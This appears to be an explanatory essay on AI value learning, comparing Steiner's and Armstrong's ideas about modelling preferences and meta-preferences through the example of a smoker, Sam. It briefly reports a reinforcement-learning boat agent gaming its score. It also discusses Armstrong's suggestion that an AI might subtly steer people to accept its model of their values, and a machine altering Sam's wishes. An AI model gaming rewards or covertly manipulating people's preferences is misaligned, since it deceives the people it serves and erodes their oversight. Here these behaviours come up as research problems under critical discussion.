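Of the five models of Sam, only the craving model matches how he asks to be treated. Under both the cigarettes model and the whatever-he-did model, every lapse counts as Sam getting what he wanted. The physics model describes the craving in full, but gives no reason to treat it differently from any other state of his brain. The human-needs model implies that Sam would be better off not smoking, which is also his view, but it would imply this whatever he asked for.

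We could try adding Sam's request to Steiner's formula for competence, which measures how useful a model is for prediction, less its complexity. One crude way is to give a bonus of *w* bits to any model that Sam accepts:

score = competence + *w*.

Suppose the cigarettes model is 20 bits ahead on competence. The craving model then wins only if *w* is more than 20, and we can't work out what *w* should be from Sam's smoking record. A fixed bonus also loses its effect over time. If a model that Sam rejects predicts him better by 0.058 bits a day, the improvement we found for the stress model, it will overcome a bonus of 100 bits in under five years. A filter would last longer, because we would discard the models Sam rejects before choosing the most competent of the rest.

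The filter may reduce accuracy somewhat, but a helper doesn't have to use one model for everything. Steiner pointed out that a machine could plan with its most accurate model of the world and use a different one, closer to how people want to be seen, to judge what is good for them. With an accurate model, Sam's friend might predict that he'll smoke on Thursday after a stressful meeting. With the craving model, she would count that cigarette as a lapse and suggest a walk instead. Using separate models for prediction and advice removes much of the conflict between them.

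If the machine's accurate model describes Sam's neurotransmitters and the other describes temptation, the machine still needs a way to translate plans from one to the other. *Goodhart: Endgame* lists comparisons of this kind among unsolved problems.

In *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, Steiner explained why he expected a mismatch. He thought human values appear only in a narrow range of descriptions, coarser than biology but finer than population statistics, and that training a machine purely to predict would push it towards finer descriptions. A commenter objected that a machine might express our values well in lower-level terms. Steiner replied that "healthy" and a detailed description of someone's organs might pick out the same outcomes today, but would stop doing so once people could replace their organs with machines. Someone who wants to be healthy might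 accept the replacements, while someone who wants to preserve those particular organs would not.

### Goodhart's law without a true target

Steiner's own likes show why he didn't expect any single model to be the true one. When he says he likes dancing, he is thinking of his day as a series of activities, such as playing computer games or taking the bus, but when he says he likes the taste of sugar, he is thinking of brief sensations, such as the feel of sandpaper. Both descriptions are useful, and he saw no reason to believe that either, or some third description, gives the true meaning of "like". A machine still has to choose one, but he thought that choosing needn't be like gathering evidence about which is true.

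This affects how we can state Goodhart's law, because the usual version assumes that a measure has a true target. For example, *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that training errors guarantee that a system will deviate from its intended objective, and that developers can't fully capture their intentions in a formal objective.

Steiner uses "Absolute Goodhart" for the version that compares a measure with people's true values. His alternative, Relative Goodhart, compares one model of what people want with other reasonable models, especially those that people find obvious when they talk about what they want. A machine fails in this sense if it optimises hard for one model and produces results that score badly on the others.

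Both versions give the same verdict on the Soviet factory that made tiny shoes, because under any reasonable model of the planners, they wanted shoes that people could wear. The versions differ on harder questions, such as whether it is good for someone to have their brain copied into a computer by a process that destroys the original. Steiner expected similar people to disagree about this, and thought one person might answer differently after reading the same books in another order. The absolute version assumes there is a right answer that the machine might miss, while the relative version treats the disagreement between reasonable models as the warning sign.

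Steiner considered this a huge opportunity, because we can compare a model with another model even when we don't know the person's true values. But somebody has to have built the other model. Ten models fitted to Sam's smoking record might all give a high score to a plan that leaves him unable to donate a kidney, because none of them includes his willingness to give one to his sister.

We also have to decide which models are reasonable. The greedy and anti-greedy models of Sam both fit everything he does with his patches, but they rank his options in opposite orders. If we include both, their rankings will conflict on every pair of options, so we need something like Sam's own opinion to filter the models before we compare them.

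### Where reasonable models agree

People may also have a meta-preference for caution. Steiner wanted a machine to keep the world within the domain of validity of our preferences, the range of situations in which reasonable models of them roughly agree. A physicist might label Newton's laws "not valid above a tenth of the speed of light". Preferences have no such labels, but we can build many models of a person and trust them less the more they disagree. The models must agree about which outcomes are better, because two models could make identical predictions in every situation and still sometimes disagree about what is good for the person.

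For example, in one model Sam wants to quit smoking to live longer, in another he wants to stop feeling ashamed, and in a third he wants his sister to stop worrying. Nicotine patches are a good option under all three. A drug that removes his shame but leaves him smoking would be good only under the second, and a chatbot that falsely tells his sister he is doing well would be good only under the third. Both plans would put Sam in situations where the models disagree.

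Two video games show why the domain matters. In Breakout, a player moves a paddle to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks, and programs trained to maximise the score learn to play very well. The score isn't a perfect measure of what people want from the game, since bricks further back are worth more points, but a program that can only move a paddle has no way to exploit the difference with bad results. OpenAI trained another program to maximise its score in the boat-racing game Coast Runners. It learned to drive in circles and collect the same three bonuses over and over instead of finishing the race, while its boat crashed into things and caught fire.

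One commenter suggested finding the domain automatically by training several networks to estimate how good each situation is and keeping the machine in situations where their estimates agree. This might catch many problems, but networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake, in which case their estimates would still agree.

### A meal worth 1,000 out of 10

Steiner imagined using ten models of someone's taste in food to choose a meal for them. Nine of the models rate a strange new meal at 2 out of 10, and the last rates it at 1,000 out of 10. If all ten models rate an ordinary meal at 7, the choice between the two meals depends on how the machine combines the scores.

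| Rule | Strange meal | Ordinary meal |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 101.8 | 7 |
| Median | 2 | 7 |
| Lowest score | 2 | 7 |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | −197.6 | 7 |

Averaging makes sense if exactly one of the ten models is true and each is equally likely to be. The strange meal is then like a lottery ticket with a 10% chance of 1,000 points and a 90% chance of 2, which gives it an expected score of 101.8. Someone who wants the highest expected score should choose the strange meal.

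Steiner rejected this reasoning because he didn't think the models were competing guesses about a hidden fact. Even if the machine correctly predicted everything the person would do and feel during the meal, the ten models could still rate the meal differently. An absurdly high rating from one model would then reflect one way of modelling the person, not a 10% chance of a wonderful outcome. He preferred rules that give more weight to pessimistic models, or that penalise a plan when some models rate it far above the rest.

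Using the median rating solves the problem of the strange meal, but it isn't always cautious. Suppose nine models rate a peanut curry at 8, while the tenth accounts for the person's peanut allergy and rates it at −1,000. The median is still 8, whereas the mean is −92.8. Choosing by the lowest rating avoids the curry, but then a single bad model can rule out any meal. The median also depends on how many models of each kind we build, so adding ten near-copies of the model that rated the strange meal highly would raise that meal's median to 1,000.

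Steiner thought that his kind of caution wouldn't make sense if there were one true model. That seems too strong, because a believer in true values can be cautious for other reasons. Suppose past meals have mostly scored within 2 points of 5, and the model that gives 1,000 is typically wrong by about 300 points in unfamiliar cases. Treating both spreads as bell curves, we should expect the strange meal to score

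5 + (2² / (2² + 300²)) × (1,000 − 5) ≈ 5.04,

even if we ignore the other nine models. The ordinary meal is still the better choice. A commenter on Steiner's posts had raised the statistical problem behind this correction, and Steiner agreed that allowing for it would keep a machine close to the data it learned from.

The two views still lead to different research. If one model is true, finding out whether it is the one that rates the meal at 1,000 could be worth a lot of effort. Steiner would expect that effort to reveal more about the person but not which model is true, so the machine would still have to ask how the person wants it to choose between them.

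### Armstrong's synthesis

Stuart Armstrong also wanted to use meta-preferences, but his aim was to build a single utility function for each person. Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human’s preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes his research agenda as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning in which people supply the assumptions and the AI does most of the inferring of preferences.

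Armstrong starts with what he calls partial preferences, which are comparisons a person makes in a mental model between situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich or poor. Two people who behave identically can have different mental models, and therefore different partial preferences, which is how he avoids the problem raised by his own result with Mindermann. He admits that counting these comparisons as preferences is a normative assumption.

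The person has never considered most of the comparisons a machine would need, so Armstrong would also use the answers they would give to short hypothetical questions. The questions must be short because a long one could create the preference it was meant to discover. He would group similar answers, extend them to new situations, put them on a common scale and add them up, giving stronger preferences more weight. Meta-preferences then raise or lower the weights of the preferences they are about.

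Sam prefers a cigarette to no cigarette with a weight of 5, and healthy lungs to damaged ones with a weight of 3, so the total favours smoking by 2 points. If his meta-preference against the craving cuts its weight by 20%, to 4, the total still favours smoking. If it cuts the weight by 60%, to 2, the total favours abstaining. The answer changes at a cut of 40%, so the advice depends on measuring how strongly Sam holds his meta-preference. Armstrong didn't think a meta-preference should automatically prevail, since a vague wish to meet some formal standard shouldn't override a strong love for a particular person.

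Armstrong's agenda also treats reasoning as part of what a person wants. *Toy model #6* describes rationality as just one way of resolving contradictions between lower-level preferences. The result can differ considerably from an informed or idealised desire. Armstrong would remove preferences that rest on false beliefs, but his agenda would still give a selfish or bigoted person a utility function that reflects those traits.

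He preferred a utility function to a looser collection of preferences because he thought it would be more stable if the person or machine could modify itself. He gave his approach at least a 10% chance of leading to safe AI, and a 95% chance of producing ideas that would help other methods.

Despite their different methods, Steiner and Armstrong agreed that the utility function exists only in the AI's model of the person, so the AI has no "actual preferences" to check it against. Steiner made this point in a comment, and Armstrong replied that it was one reason he wrote of synthesising preferences rather than learning them. When Armstrong tried ranking films himself, he took the exercise as evidence that people construct their preferences as they go, with no single clear outcome, though he described his efforts as pretty sloppy.

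Steiner mainly objected that the agenda specified too many parts by hand. Image recognition researchers had spent years designing features for computers to look for, but large models with plenty of computing power eventually did better without them. He wanted a machine to learn the whole structure of a person's preferences in a similar way. He hadn't formalised his own proposal either. When a reader asked about this, he said a formal version would still contain parameters that hid hard problems, such as a measure of how closely a model resembles an agent.

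### A circle with two resting points

To model Sam as he wants, a machine must first learn how he wants to be modelled, and it can only learn that by using some model of him. If it starts with the craving model, it treats Sam's request as sincere and keeps that model. If it starts with a cigarettes model in which Sam also wants to please his doctor, it interprets the request as another attempt to please the doctor and keeps the cigarettes model. Either choice is consistent with the meta-preferences the machine infers, so requiring that consistency doesn't determine which model to use.

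Steiner accepted the circularity but replied that a machine has to start somewhere, and that even choosing to learn human values rather than those of evolution is a judgement of the same kind. People are in a similar position when they interpret a friend's request to be understood in a certain way. This reply shows that some starting point is unavoidable, but not that Sam's is a good one.

Evidence can sometimes help decide between the two models. If someone offers Sam the pill that stops people smoking, and the doctor won't find out whether he takes it, the craving model predicts that he'll probably take it and the cigarettes model predicts that he'll refuse. The result wouldn't convince someone who thinks Sam takes pills by mistake, because a model that reverses both his wants and his competence predicts the same behaviour. The machine's designers have to rule out that reading before they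 begin.

The process may also never end. Sam can have a view about his meta-preference, and a view about that view. Steiner described two ways to handle this. We could look for a fixed point, a set of views that someone holding them would approve of, but Sam's case shows that there may be several. Or we could treat each level as a correction to the one below and hope that the corrections shrink quickly. If the first correction changes a score by 2 points and each later one is at most half as large as the one before, together they can't change the score by more than 4 points.

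Steiner compared acting on one's meta-preferences to water flowing downhill. The water may settle in a nearby lake, where the person is still recognisably human but a little more consistent. Or it may run all the way to the ocean, a dull state that many different people would reach and that preserves little of their starting point. He thought nearby lakes were the better places to end up, but noted that people can also change in sudden jumps, which makes it hard to say what is nearby. Daniel Kokotajlo suggested that one jump might count as a short distance. Steiner more or less agreed that jumps needn't ruin the comparison, but said he didn't know how to define distance.

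### Conflicting and mistaken requests

Meta-preferences can also conflict. Armstrong's example is someone who wants a simple moral system but thinks values are fragile and that simplifying them would lose something important. Sam might ask a machine on Sunday to ignore his cravings, then tell it on Monday to stop treating him like a patient.

Armstrong would weigh conflicting requests against each other. Steiner would look for further preferences about how to resolve the conflict, which he thought people often have. For example, most people would think it wrong for a machine to settle every moral deadlock by choosing whichever option produced more paperclips, even if they couldn't object to any single decision. But someone in a discussion of Armstrong's ideas doubted that most people have more than about two levels of preferences. When two of their values clash, people often seem to go by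 their feelings and the people around them rather than by any principle, in which case a machine that reported a principle would have invented it.

People can also be wrong about how others should model them. Sam might insist that he smokes out of pure weakness and deserves no help, because he has never heard that medicines can reduce cravings. Steiner warned that people often say things about this kind of reasoning "that would be disastrous if implemented". When another reader worried that many people have terrible meta-preferences, Armstrong replied that he would give more weight to their ordinary preferences in those cases. That is sensible, but someone has to decide which cases those are, and can't do so by relying on the person's own views.

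Many requests about how to be modelled are conditional. *Conditional meta-preferences* gives examples such as wanting to accept a philosophical position if someone presents a very convincing argument for it. If Sam wants to be modelled as weak only if no medicine would help, then telling him about medicines respects his request. But the same openness makes him easier to manipulate, since a persuasive enough machine could find a convincing argument for almost anything. Armstrong therefore allowed conditions that a short piece of information could satisfy and excluded those that would require long persuasion.

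A machine might also find it easier to change Sam than to help him. In *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, Zinke distinguishes changing the facts to fit someone's preferences from changing the preferences to fit the facts, and argues that changing the preferences sometimes seems morally right. A grieving person may be better off if they stop wanting what they can't have. But a machine could also remove Sam's wish to quit, and he would then satisfy his preferences nine days in ten. Sam's present meta-preferences count against that plan, but he might approve of it afterwards, so the machine needs a rule that gives priority to the views he held before it intervened.

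Armstrong's agenda contains an awkward exception to such a rule. He expected people to reject any account of what they really wanted simply because it came from a machine. He suggested that if the utility function seemed safe, we might want the AI to subtly steer people towards accepting it. A commenter asked why the AI shouldn't let people change the function themselves, and warned that people would trust the AI less if they discovered the manipulation. The agenda also includes Tim Genewein's suggestion to involve people in building the function, which avoids this problem.

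Value profiles, which people can correct, and the interviews for moral graphs give people a little say in how they are modelled. With both, it remains unclear whether the system's underlying model changes as the person asks. Steiner noted in his posts that language models are good at stating meta-preferences, such as "Saying 'It's good to rob a bank' is bad", but he was dissatisfied with the ways of making them act on such statements. Researchers could test whether the underlying model changes by giving Sam two profiles that predict his choices equally well, letting him reject one, and checking whether the system's advice changes in unfamiliar situations as well as familiar ones.

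### When every option is unfamiliar

A commenter on *Goodhart: Endgame* pointed out that we can't always stay in situations where our models agree, because the future will differ from the past, especially if we want AI systems to invent new technologies. Even when we can, being that cautious means missing some better outcomes. If a new treatment could end Sam's addiction, a machine that avoided unfamiliar outcomes might leave him smoking.

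Steiner replied mainly about situations chosen because they make our judgements unreliable. He wouldn't trust his own evaluations there, and would want a machine to detect the problem and avoid those situations. The commenter agreed, but these cases are easier than those where every option is new. For some of the harder cases, a machine could ask people about examples on which its models disagree, as another commenter proposed. Steiner doubted that this would be enough, because people give contradictory answers about remote situations and rarely have time to think them through.

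Armstrong later worked on extending old concepts to new situations. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he compared this to physics, where the concept of energy changed somewhat with relativity but was clearly continuous with the earlier one. He used the term "model splintering" for the breakdown of the old concepts, and Steiner credits him with describing Goodhart's law as model splintering for values.

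In a more everyday example from Armstrong's earlier agenda, people who want "natural" products often assume that natural things are healthy, traditional and non-polluting. If technology makes it hard to say what is natural, a machine can still try to preserve those other qualities. This works when they favour the same choice. But if a new food is healthier and breaks with tradition, the machine has to know which quality mattered more to the person, who may never have considered the question. Physicists could also test their new concept of energy by experiment, whereas an extended concept of what Sam wants has to be checked against people's judgements, including his.

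### Many models or many preferences?

Another commenter thought that Steiner's talk of models could be put in more familiar terms. We could say that a person has two preferences that conflict in unfamiliar situations, rather than that two models of the person disagree there. In the trolley problem, for example, someone can save several people from a runaway trolley by diverting it towards one person. Most of us dislike killing and like saving lives, and here the two preferences conflict.

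Steiner was happy with the rephrasing but thought it would mislead people if it were the only one used. People can model even a thermostat in several ways, and no one would suppose it contains several little agents bargaining with each other. He expected there to be something like 10,000 overlapping models of a person, many of them simple patterns or larger models that already include the person's inner conflicts.

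The commenter seems right that the wording matters little for the trolley problem, but the translation fails for the disagreement between the cigarettes model and the craving model. Someone who says that Sam has a real preference for quitting and a craving that conflicts with it has already accepted the craving model, because under the cigarettes model he wants to smoke and has no wish to quit.
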